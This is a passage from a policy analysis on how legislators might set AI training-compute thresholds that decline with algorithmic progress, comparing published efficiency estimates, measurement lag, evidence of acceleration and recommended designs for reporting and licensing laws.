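A narrow error range can be badly misleading about the schedule. Patel and Han estimate 1.57x a year, with a range of only 1.49x to 1.65x. Over three years, the two ends of that range lead to thresholds of 3.0 x 10^25 and 2.2 x 10^25, which are close enough for almost any legal purpose. The 6x rate leads to 4.6 x 10^23, almost 50x below the lower of the two. Repeating Patel and Han's experiments with more computing power would narrow their range but not this gap, because the 6x rate comes from finished models, which include post-training gains that the experiments leave out.

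In his newsletter for Epoch AI, Ho collects observational studies of algorithmic progress whose error bars together run from about 1.1x to 300x a year. A threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP and falls for three years would end up about 20 million times lower at the fastest of these rates than at the slowest.

Ho and colleagues' later interval of 1.5x to 64x happens to include all six rates in the schedule table, but it doesn't account for the disagreement between the studies. It reflects doubt about which equation best fits the loss of models released up to 2023. It doesn't allow for the possibility that a law should follow benchmark scores instead of loss, or that finished models have improved faster than models before post-training. An estimate of a different quantity wouldn't confirm the result by falling inside the interval or contradict it by falling outside.

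Pooling studies into one estimate does not solve this problem, because the resulting range depends on which studies are included and how they are weighted. Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency into a central rate of about 2.5x a year, with a range of about 1.5x to 7.5x. That range excludes both of Scher's figures for MIRI. The pool relies mainly on a price-based estimate of how efficiently models run, which suits Tadepalli's question about AI research but not a threshold on training compute.

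More data can narrow the interval around a study's estimate, but much of the disagreement between studies arises because they estimate different quantities, and a legislator has to settle that part by deciding which quantity the threshold should track. The remaining uncertainty is at least as wide as the intervals around the estimates of that quantity.

### Two effects of delay

Even a rate that was accurate for its period is out of date by the time a law uses it. The *measurement lag* is the time between the last model in an estimate's data and the date when a threshold based on that estimate applies. This lag can cause two errors, which need separate corrections.

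A delay between measurement and enactment makes a legal threshold start too high. Suppose researchers study models released up to the end of 2023 and conclude that a certain capability takes 10^26 FLOP. A law passed two years later sets the threshold at 10^26 and lowers it 3x a year from the day of enactment. If the compute required has also been falling 3x a year, it has dropped ninefold by then, to 1.1 x 10^25. The threshold is 9x too high on its first day and stays that way for as long as both keep falling at 3x a year. In general, the threshold is too high by the annual factor raised to the power of the lag in years. A two-year lag makes it 36x too high at a rate of 6x a year, and 256x too high at 16x.

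To correct this error, the statute can state the date its starting level refers to and count t in the formula from that date. Alternatively, an agency can test current models shortly before the law takes effect and set a new starting level. Either change removes the error, even if the rate comes from older data.

California's threshold shows why the date should be explicit. Its figure of 10^26 first appeared in the federal order of October 2023. If the state assumed that some capability required that much compute at the time, and began lowering the figure 3x a year in January 2027, the schedule would start more than 30x too high. On Heim's reading, the order's drafters chose a level above every known model, so the figure may never have matched a particular capability. In that case the state could not correct the schedule by backdating it, and would need to choose a capability and measure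 the compute it requires now.

The other error arises if the rate has changed since the data ended. If the law uses a rate of 3x a year and the true rate has become 10x, the threshold is 3.3x too high after one year, 11x after two and 37x after three. Backdating the formula can't correct this error, because the formula still uses the old rate. The table shows the two errors separately and together, for a law with a two-year lag and a rate that changed as soon as the data ended.

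| Time since enactment | Late start only (true rate still 3x) | Changed rate only (starting level correct) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| At enactment | 9x too high | none | 100x too high |
| One year | 9x | 3.3x | 330x |
| Two years | 9x | 11x | 1,100x |
| Three years | 9x | 37x | 3,700x |

Backdating a law with both errors would reduce the total error by a factor of nine, but the threshold would still be about 410 times too high three years after enactment. The remaining error is (10/3)^5, which comes from five years of unnoticed faster progress, two before enactment and three after.

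A fixed schedule sets the threshold too low when algorithmic progress slows. If progress slowed to 1.5x a year while the law kept dividing the threshold by 3 each year, the threshold would be 8x too low after three years.

### The age of each estimate

The newest models in the main estimates range in age from less than one year to about seven. The ages below run from the end of each estimate's last year of data to December 2026.

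| Estimate | Rate | Last data year | Published | Age of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 1.7x | 2019 | May 2020 | 7 years |
| Ho and colleagues, loss | 2.7x | 2023 | March 2024 | 3 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small-scale experiments | 2.1x | 2023 | 2025, revised 2026 | 3 years |
| Whitfill and colleagues, task length | 3.5x | 2025 | 2025 | 1 year |
| Scher for MIRI, least compute at each score | 16x or 60x | 2025 | 2025 | 1 year |
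| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6x | 2025 | December 2025 | 1 year |
| Patel and Han, designs and data | 1.57x | 2025 | 2026 | 1 year |
| Gundlach, GPT-2 speedrun | 1.6x | 2026 | 2026 | under 1 year |

The data behind an estimate can be older than its publication date suggests. Gundlach and colleagues revised their paper in 2026, but the innovations they test date from 2012 to 2023. Even the last year of data can make an estimate seem too recent, because an average rate describes the whole period. If progress has changed gradually, the average for 2012 to 2023 describes the rate around the end of 2017, about nine years ago. Scher's data run from 2023 to 2025, so their midpoint is in 2024.

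However, a shorter, more recent period gives a less precise trend. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) makes this point about setting a baseline for the speed of AI progress. If progress has accelerated, a baseline that starts in 2024 gives a somewhat higher trend. A legislator faces the same choice between a precise average of old progress and a noisy estimate of recent progress.

Using a newer estimate doesn't settle the rate either, because the five studies with data from 2025 or later include both the slowest and the fastest figures in the table. The disagreement therefore comes far more from what the studies measure than from how old they are.

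Old figures can also look current because new publications repeat them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI guided by more than 100 experts, was published in February 2026. It still cites the 2024 study for efficiency improvements of 3x a year and adds that the evidence cannot rule out 2x to 6x. This range matches the interval of 1.8x to 6.3x in the first version of Ho and colleagues' paper. When the report came out, the data were more than two years old and Ho's team had already published a much wider interval. Three months later, *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) took the same 3x from Epoch AI's online dashboard to study how much developers should spend on training. A legislator who saw 3x in both could easily mistake it for a measurement made in 2026.

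Bengio and colleagues also show how easy it is to make a mistake when projecting a range of growth rates forward. They write that progress at the upper bound of current estimates could let developers match a capability with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. But the upper bound, 6x a year, compounds to about 1,300x over four years. A 100-fold saving in that time corresponds to 3.2x a year, which is close to their central figure, and a tenfold saving corresponds to 1.8x. A regulator who treated 100x as the worst case would therefore be planning for roughly the central estimate.

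The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), handled the starting date better. Published in January 2025, it converted 3x a year into a total improvement of about 27x by the end of 2026. That is three years of improvement (3^3 = 27), counted from around the end of 2023, when the data in Ho and colleagues' study end. Counting from the report's publication would have given only about 9x.

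Part of the lag comes from secrecy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists uncertain compute figures for models released since 2024 as the main weakness in the evidence on algorithmic efficiency, and asks companies to publish those figures. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report certain indicators of AI research, including improvements in algorithmic efficiency. Either measure would give an agency newer data, but some lag would remain because the data would take time to collect and analyse.

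### Evidence that progress has sped up

Whether an old rate is still accurate depends on how much the pace of progress has changed since the data ended. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* provides the best evidence of a change. It used a combined scale to measure the capability of the leading models over time, then fitted two straight lines to the results. The lines fit best with a break in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and by 0.689 units a year afterwards, a 1.95-fold acceleration.

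The estimated acceleration falls just short of the twofold increase that the team had set as its threshold. When the team ran the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still found one in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period. The team recommends using the method to flag possible accelerations that other evidence should then confirm. METR's time horizons provide some of that evidence, because their doubling time may have shortened from seven months to four in 2024, a 1.75-fold acceleration. But the two measures cover many of the same models, so they are not fully independent.

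Faster capability growth doesn't by itself show that the compute needed for a fixed capability is falling faster. Capability also rises when developers train models with more compute, let them write longer answers, or train them for the skills benchmarks test. In the paper's main estimate, the leading models improved by 0.55 units a year, but only about 0.3 of that would have come from better algorithms at a fixed amount of training compute.

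The same approach can show that the acceleration is weak evidence for any one annual factor. At the paper's average k of 0.168, training compute that grows 4.5x a year adds 0.168 x ln 4.5, or 0.25 units, to capability each year. Subtracting this from the yearly growth in capability and dividing the remainder by 0.168 gives the natural logarithm of the annual factor. That factor depends on what else contributed to the growth after April 2024.

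| Period and assumption | Growth in capability | Implied annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024, training compute growing 4.5x a year | 0.352 | 1.8x |
| After, with all of the extra growth from longer answers and training for the tests | 0.689 | 1.8x |
| After, with half of the extra growth from those sources | 0.689 | 5x |
| After, with none of it from those sources | 0.689 | 13x |
| After, with none of it from those sources and no growth in training compute | 0.689 | 60x |

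These figures are illustrations, and the value of 0.168 is very uncertain. The third row is plausible, because Ho and Berg found that longer answers accounted for about half of the gain from early reasoning models. The last row is an extreme case, though Ho has pointed to a year of gains without much growth in training compute. The same measured acceleration could therefore require no change in the rate at which a threshold falls, or a very large one.

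The acceleration might also be a single jump from the arrival of reasoning models, since every model that advanced the frontier on this scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model. If so, it would belong in the threshold's starting level, like other one-time gains.

Studies that use one method throughout test more directly whether progress has sped up, and they show little change. Gundlach's figures for the GPT-2 speedrun imply about 1.6x a year from 2019 to 2023 and about the same from 2019 to 2026. When Scher restricted his data for MIRI to July 2024 onward, the median rose only from 16x to 17x, though most of his original data already came from that period. The speedrun fixes the training data and leaves out post-training, so it would miss an acceleration from either source. Ho thinks progress may have sped up in recent years, but says he is unsure how fast it was before the rise of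 post-training. His best guess of 10x a year isn't evidence of a speed-up from the 2024 estimate of 3x, because it includes post-training and the older figure doesn't.

AI systems' growing role in AI research is another reason to expect faster progress. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. In August 2026, they completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. Epoch AI studied the people who contribute to OpenAI's coding software, Codex. The share of working days on which they added code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later.

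These figures describe the work that goes into research. More code produces a better training method only if researchers also have good ideas and enough compute to test them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tries to estimate how gains in model capability affect research productivity. By its rough calculation, each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index has raised research productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared, while a self-sustaining acceleration would need about 15% per point. The paper also finds that the effect has been growing recently.

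If the effect became strong enough, no fixed anchor rate would work. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI research were fully automated, the pace of progress could increase tenfold within about a year and a half, provided that returns to research stayed at their historical level and no other bottleneck appeared. Because the annual factor compounds, a tenfold increase in pace would turn 3x a year into 3^10, or about 59,000x a year. At that pace, a threshold that fell 3x a year would become irrelevant within months.

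Progress could also slow. Tadepalli notes that staff numbers at leading laboratories have been growing by about 2.4x a year, and estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort made AI only about 2.1x more efficient. If hiring slowed and AI systems did not make up the difference, efficiency would probably improve more slowly. Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for 2030, developed by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They range from a halt in progress to a dramatic acceleration, and all four are judged plausible. If algorithmic progress stopped just as a schedule began cutting the threshold by a factor of three each year, the threshold would be 27x too low after three years.

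There is fairly good evidence that AI capabilities have improved faster since 2024, but much weaker evidence that the compute needed for a fixed capability has also been falling faster, because the latter depends on compute figures that companies don't publish. A change in the rate of decline is still likely enough that a legislator should work out how far off it would put the schedule.

### What happens when the rate is too slow or too fast

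If the law lowers the threshold too slowly, developers can train models with the targeted capability using less compute than the threshold. Suppose the law halves the threshold every 8.4 months, but the compute needed for the capability actually falls 16-fold each year. After three years, the threshold is 5.1 x 10^24 FLOP, while the capability requires only 2.4 x 10^22 FLOP. A developer could use up to 210 times the compute required without incurring a duty.

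If the threshold is too high, a reporting law misses some reports, which later reports can partly replace, but the damage may be permanent when the law is meant to prevent a dangerous model from existing. Barnett considers developing such a model almost impossible to reverse, because its developer can copy it like any other file and no government could verify that every copy was gone. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a small cluster. Regulators who missed the training run would therefore have to monitor far more computers to stop people from using the model. Barnett considers this much harder than restricting training.

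If a schedule lowers the threshold too slowly, the agency will also have trouble noticing, because developers below the threshold file no reports. It may first learn of a capable model when someone else tests or misuses it. If the agency recalculated the rate only from the reports it received, it would miss the most efficient models, and the new rate would tend to be too slow as well.

If the threshold falls too fast, the law will cover developers whose models lack the capability it targets. Suppose the law assumes progress of 16x a year and the true halving time is 8.4 months. After three years the threshold would be 2.4 x 10^22 FLOP, which is 210 times too low. It would cover models such as Orca, whose own training took about 8 x 10^22 FLOP. At 6x a year, the threshold would reach the same level after about four and a half years. Each reduction brings in developers with smaller budgets,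 for whom a fixed cost such as an outside safety test is a larger burden.

A threshold that fell 60x a year would next reach academic work. In just under four years it would drop below 10^19 FLOP, the compute Patel and Han used to train their largest comparison models. After five years it would be 1.3 x 10^17 FLOP, less than the compute used to train AlexNet in 2012. The largest of Gundlach and colleagues' small transformers would exceed that threshold several times over. A university group would then need to count its operations, and perhaps seek permission, before running the kind of experiment that measures algorithmic progress.

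The definition of a covered model can exempt some of these researchers. California's law applies only to broadly trained, general-purpose models, so it would not reach an image classifier at any threshold. It would still reach the small language models that many academic groups study. Unlike the developers that a slow schedule misses, these groups would know that the law applied to them and could complain, so an agency would probably discover this error sooner. By then, some groups might have abandoned their projects or moved them elsewhere.

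## Choosing the anchor

A legislator has to write one rate into the formula, and any error in that rate compounds every year. The six tests for an anchor rate narrow the choice, but no published estimate passes them all.

| Candidate | Right quantity | Right kind of model | Scale of the threshold | Reproducible | Recent | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-based: Ho and colleagues, about 3x a year | Partly: catch-up progress, but in loss and without post-training | Pass: language models | Fail: mostly below 10^22 FLOP | Pass: public code and data | Fail: ends in 2023 | Partly: central rates of 2.7x to 3.9x, very wide intervals |
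| Experimental: *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2.1x | Partly: compute for a fixed loss, without post-training | Pass: language models | Fail: runs stop near 10^18 FLOP | Pass: small runs that others can repeat | Fail: methods up to 2023 | Partly: 1.3x to 2.6x, depending on scale and slope |
| Statistical benchmark: *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 6x | Pass: compute for a given capability | Pass: finished general-purpose models | Pass: includes models near 10^25 FLOP | Partly: public scores, but many compute figures are estimates | Pass: ends in 2025 | Fail: 2.7x to 20x, depending on method |
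| Direct benchmark: Scher for MIRI, 16x | Pass: least compute at each score | Pass: finished general-purpose models | Pass: includes models near 10^25 FLOP | Partly: public scores, but many compute figures are estimates | Pass: ends in 2025 | Partly: the median holds in most checks, the average does not |
| Vision: Hernandez and Brown, 1.7x; Erdil and Besiroglu, 2.5x | Pass: compute for a fixed accuracy | Fail: image classifiers | Fail: AlexNet took under 10^18 FLOP | Pass: public models and results | Fail: published in 2020 and 2022 | Partly: the two methods disagree |
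| Post-training: Anthropic, 3x | Fail: covers only gains after the main run | Pass: language models | Unknown: no published data | Fail: no published derivation | Unknown: no published data | Fail: one 10x gain becomes 1.6x to 10x a year, depending on the period |

The vision estimates are unsuitable because they describe image classifiers. The post-training figure is also unsuitable, because it covers only part of the progress and has no published evidence behind it. The loss-based and experimental estimates are easier to check, but they end in 2023, rely mostly on small models and leave out post-training.

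The two benchmark estimates are the better starting point because they measure the right quantity in the right kind of model. Their results vary a lot with the method, but frequent reviews limit the error from an unstable rate, while they can't make up for a study's omission of post-training. The slower estimates mainly show a pace that progress in finished models probably exceeds.

### Four ways to reach one number

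If the law adopts a single study, companies and courts can read the method, rerun the analysis and see where the number came from. But this assumes that one study suits the law better than any other, and a company could challenge the choice by pointing to another study. A legislator would have to explain either why Ho and colleagues' 3x was more suitable than Scher's 16x, which comes from newer and finished models, or why Scher's published median from a few dozen models should outweigh a conference paper that used 231.

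Pooling several studies avoids depending on any one of them. Tadepalli does this to estimate how fast AI becomes more efficient at a fixed task, averaging the natural logarithms of four annual factors.

| Input | Logarithm of the annual factor | Annual factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running open-weight models at a fixed science score, adjusted for hardware | 1.17 | 3.2x | 1/2 |
| Compute for a fixed language-model loss | 0.99 | 2.7x | 1/6 |
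| Experimental gains that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 1.1x | 1/6 |
| Compute for a fixed accuracy in image recognition | 0.92 | 2.5x | 1/6 |

The weighted average is 1.17/2 + (0.99 + 0.09 + 0.92)/6, or 0.92, which corresponds to about 2.5x a year. Tadepalli gives the price estimate the most weight because the paper is about the cost of running AI researchers. The estimate gets no more than half the weight because it comes from a few open-weight models over a short period. The other three inputs cover roughly a decade and count operations directly.

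Pooling assumes that the inputs measure nearly the same thing and that each deserves its weight. Both assumptions are questionable for a law about training compute. Without the price estimate, which concerns running models, the other three average 1.9x a year. Without the experimental input, the pool rises to 3.0x. That input also omits the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* credits with 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. An equal-weight pool of three estimates from finished models (6x, 16x and the 3.5x from task length) gives 7x. After three years, a threshold falling 1.9x a year would be about 45 times as high as one falling 7x a year.

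The pool's 95% interval runs from 1.5x to 7.5x, which excludes one of its inputs, 1.1x. The interval is too narrow because Tadepalli averages the uncertainty within each source and doesn't add the disagreement between sources. A legislator who pools studies should include both.

Expert judgement can allow for flaws that no formula captures. In his newsletter for Epoch AI, Ho estimates progress at 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Unlike most published estimates, his figure accounts for post-training compute, so it suits a law that counts such compute. Using the figure means trusting that he weighed the evidence well, which nobody can check by repeating a calculation. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10x a year would make the newer model's methods about a million times as efficient. Ho finds that hard to believe because the two designs are fairly similar.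 He thinks better data and gains that grow with scale both contribute to the increase, but he isn't sure they explain all of it.

A legislator could rely less on one person by asking several experts separately and publishing their answers. Scher expects 20x. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* with Ho and others, questions Scher's method but agrees that 3x is too low for catch-up progress. Both have read the same few studies, so their agreement counts for less than it would if they had separate evidence.

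The remaining approach is to choose the cautious end of a range. This assumes that the range reflects the real uncertainty and that one kind of error matters much more than the other. But the fast end is the cautious choice for public safety, while the slow end is the cautious choice for small developers. On Ho's interval, a threshold starting at 10^26 FLOP would fall in three years to 8 x 10^20 at the fast end and 1.25 x 10^25 at the slow end.

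The use of an 80% interval is also a convention. If Ho's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 95% interval would run from about 0.85x to 117x. A threshold tied to the slow end would then rise slightly each year instead of falling. A company could fairly ask why the law used 80% and not 95%.

### An anchor for unequal costs

A less arbitrary way to decide how cautious to be is to compare the harm of missing capable models with the burden of covering harmless ones. The illustrative calculation below is not from Ho's newsletter.

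Ho's 80% interval runs from a fifth of his central rate to five times that rate, so it is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. A *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve, fits it exactly. The base-10 logarithms of the central rate (10x) and the top of the interval (50x) are 1 and about 1.70, a difference of about 0.70. In a bell curve, the top of an 80% interval lies 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, so one standard deviation is 0.70/1.28, or about 0.55.

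Suppose the cost of an error grows in proportion to its size on the logarithmic scale. A threshold that is 100 times too high then costs twice as much as one that is ten times too high. Now suppose a legislator considers raising the anchor rate slightly. If the true rate is higher than the anchor, the change reduces the cost of missed models. If the true rate is lower, the change adds to the cost of covering harmless ones. The expected cost is lowest where these effects balance:

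cost of missing x chance that the true rate is higher = cost of over-covering x chance that the true rate is lower

If missing a capable model is as bad as covering a harmless one, the true rate must be equally likely to lie above or below the anchor, so the best anchor is the median, 10x a year. If missing a capable model is three times as bad, the true rate must be three times as likely to lie below the anchor as above it. The anchor is then the 75th percentile, which is 0.67 standard deviations above the median on a log scale. Its base-10 logarithm is 1.37, so the anchor is about 23x a year. If covering a harmless model is three times as bad instead, the anchor is the 25th percentile, about 4.3x a year.

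| Cost of missing a capable model, relative to covering a harmless one | Percentile | Anchor on Ho's judgement | Threshold after three years, from 10^26 | Anchor on Scher's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 25th | 4.3x | 1.3 x 10^24 | 6x |
| Equal | 50th | 10x | 1.0 x 10^23 | 20x |
| Three times | 75th | 23x | 7.9 x 10^21 | 67x |
| Ten times | 91st | 53x | 6.5 x 10^20 | 220x |

The same percentile applies at every date, because errors in both directions grow at the same pace.

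The last column shows a weakness of the rule, which is that it moves the anchor further from the median as uncertainty grows. Scher's 80% interval of 2x to 200x is wider than Ho's. At a cost ratio of three to one, his forecast leads to an anchor of 67x, almost three times Ho's, though his central rate is only twice as high. A legislator could therefore end up with an extreme rate mainly because the evidence is poor.

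The assumption that harm grows in proportion to the error is also doubtful. One missed model might do all the harm that the law was meant to prevent, so further error in that direction would add little. Over-coverage may get worse faster than the rule assumes, because many more developers train at small scales than at large ones. No study supplies the three-to-one ratio, which is a political judgement. Finally, the lognormal curve estimates percentiles that Ho did not report. The choice of curve matters little for the 75th percentile, which lies between two rates Ho reported, and more for the 91st, which lies beyond them.

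A legislator who proposes a rate can still use the rule to check it, by working out which cost ratio would justify the rate and asking whether that ratio is reasonable.

### A reporting duty

Suppose a law requires developers to tell an agency about any model that might have a certain capability. The agency has just tested current models and found that training one with the capability takes at least 10^26 FLOP. If the law covers a harmless model, its developer has to do some paperwork, but if it misses a capable one, the government won't know that the model exists.

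The anchor should be 16x a year, the median from Scher's analysis for MIRI, and the threshold should stop falling at 10^24 FLOP. Based on Ho's judgement, 16x is the right anchor if missing a model is about 1.8 times as bad as covering a harmless one. That ratio is modest, given that the duty is to fill in a form. A higher ratio would in theory justify a faster rate, but 16x is a published median that others can recalculate.

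Scher's lines rest on a handful of models with uncertain compute figures, and a developer could object to the rate on those grounds. The objection would be strong if the rate ran for ten years, but it runs for 20 months, until the threshold reaches 10^24 and stays there. At 10x a year the threshold would take 24 months to reach that level, and at 6x it would take 31. The dispute over the rate is therefore about whether some developers start reporting several months earlier than they should.

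Although 3x a year is the better-known estimate, even Shah considers it too low for catch-up progress. At that rate, the threshold would also take more than four years to reach 10^24.

A training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.25 million if each Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, sustains 4 x 10^14 operations a second and costs $1.80 an hour, a price that Heim assumes and calls optimistic. Small developers might say that the threshold will reach them within two years, but a developer that spends that much on one run can afford to file a report. Typical university experiments stay far below that level. The stop level also keeps the formula away from scales where, according to the experimental evidence, architectural gains shrink.

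The duty should count only the main training run, because Scher's compute figures mostly cover only that run. A company might then move compute from the main run into post-training to stay below the threshold. Scher's rate already reflects past shifts like this, since it compares the scores of finished models with the compute of their main runs. It would not account for a sudden, much larger shift, so the agency should check for one at each review. If the law counts post-training as well, 16x is probably too fast and will bring in extra developers, which is tolerable in a reporting law.

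### A licence or a ban

A licence requires permission before training, and a ban rules it out. Under either rule, covering a harmless model may end a lawful project. Missing a dangerous one may be worse, because its development may be irreversible. Comparing the harms can't settle which error to risk, since both are serious and nobody knows their ratio.

The way out is to treat the rate and the starting level separately. A safety margin in the starting level protects the public at once and, unlike one in the rate, doesn't grow. The anchor should therefore be slow, at 3x a year, and the law should combine it with two other rules:

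1. The threshold starts at a quarter of the compute that the capability needs. If the capability needs 10^26 FLOP, the threshold starts at 2.5 x 10^25.
2. Every six months, the agency finds the least compute that now suffices and resets the threshold to a quarter of it. The formula lowers the threshold between these resets.

Critics will probably object that 3x a year is too slow for a law meant to prevent catastrophe. On Ho's judgement, it would be the right anchor only if over-coverage were about five times as bad as missing a dangerous model, which few supporters of a ban would accept. The resets address this. Over six months, a rate of 3x a year lowers the threshold by a factor of 1.7, to 1.4 x 10^25 FLOP. The compute needed for a dangerous model would have to fall almost sevenfold in that time, a rate of 48x a year, to drop below the threshold. The margin therefore covers nearly all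 of Ho's 80% interval, without the law having to set a rate of 50x a year.

A developer would object that 3x a year is too fast, because small-scale experiments show only about 2x or less. Those experiments leave out post-training, so 3x is unlikely to be too fast for finished models. Even if true progress is 2x a year, the resets limit the error. After six months, the threshold would be 4.9 times too low instead of the intended four.

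The law might also slow progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that if the largest gains appear only in large training runs, limits on compute would make those gains harder to use and even to discover. A rate measured while developers were scaling freely could then overstate progress under a ban, which is another reason to choose a slow anchor. The extrapolation behind that argument is uncertain, so the law shouldn't depend on the slowdown.

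The law needs a formula even if an agency also resets the threshold, because the formula keeps the threshold falling when a reset doesn't happen. The expert panel that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would do without one, but a panel can miss a meeting, run out of money or fail to agree. The agency would also need the power to act quickly. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that the European Commission can already update the AI Act's threshold without the full approval of Parliament.

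The resets are difficult because no lawful model should have the prohibited capability. Like the proposed panel, the agency would have to track the compute needed for known scores on broader tests and assume that the compute needed for the dangerous capability has fallen in proportion, which may be wrong. Still, a reset requires verified compute for only one model, the most efficient at a given score, while estimating a yearly rate requires it for several models over a long period. If no such model has appeared, the threshold follows the formula.

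The main drawback of this design is the fourfold margin, which deliberately covers models with too little compute for the capability. This is easier to accept if the threshold triggers a licence requirement rather than a ban. The threshold is then only a first filter, as Heim recommends, and a developer inside the margin can get permission by presenting test results from earlier models. A ban gives developers no such chance, so justifying one requires much greater confidence in the measured starting level.

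Enforcement also limits how far the threshold can usefully fall. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) defines the *enforcement breaking point* as the threshold at which a method of enforcement stops working. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could still monitor declared facilities and track new chips as the threshold falls, though at greater cost because more people could break the rules, and that the search for hidden facilities would fail first. Satellites reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI has traced most of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a company, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

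At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days, so a site that satellites might miss could already train a model at the European threshold. About 320 of them could reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days and would be much easier to hide.

The formula for a licence or a ban should also stop at 10^24, which it would reach after almost three years without resets. The law should set a higher stop level if the agency reports that it can no longer find unlicensed clusters of the relevant size. A threshold that nobody can enforce would mainly restrict developers who obey the law. Models below the stop level may still be unsafe, so the legislature would need other controls for them.

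### What the legal text must state

A bare figure such as "16x a year" leaves too much open for a company to know its duties or for a court to review them. The text should also state:

- **The capability level.** This means a set score on a fixed list of tests, with a spending limit per task. The starting threshold should be the compute that the agency found necessary for that score, together with the date of the finding. The formula counts time from that date.

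- **The compute counted.** The reporting duty counts the main run. The licence can count post-training too, provided that the agency uses the same count at every reset. Both should say how they treat synthetic data and the training of a teacher model.

- **The domain.** Both anchors apply to general-purpose language models. If a law borrows a rate from elsewhere, it should state any adjustment separately. Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model* does this when it forecasts progress towards transformative AI. It starts from the image-recognition rate of 2.5x a year, with an 80% interval of about 1.8x to 6x, and applies a separate multiplier for the change of domain.

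- **The date on which the data end.** For Scher's rate this is September 2025, and for Ho and colleagues' it is 2023. A reader can then see the measurement lag without having to look up the study.

- **The version of the source.** The 3x figure should cite the NeurIPS version of Ho and colleagues' paper and its halving time of 7.5 months across all specifications, because the same paper also gives 6.1 months for its preferred one. A later revision should change the law only if the legislature or agency adopts it. Tadepalli, for example, cites the superseded total of 6,930x from the MIT experiments. The pool doesn't change, because the part it uses is 2.6x in both versions, but a statute that used the total would be out of date.

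- **The date or level at which the rate stops applying.** Both schedules stop at 10^24 FLOP, and both rates should expire after two years even if the threshold hasn't reached that level. The threshold should then stay where it is until the legislature renews or replaces the rate, and the licensing agency should continue its resets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a reason for a short period. Developers can use a better training method in their very next run, so automated research could quickly reduce the compute that a capability needs. If AI research were automated, Ho would give something like a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year, he writes in his newsletter for Epoch AI.
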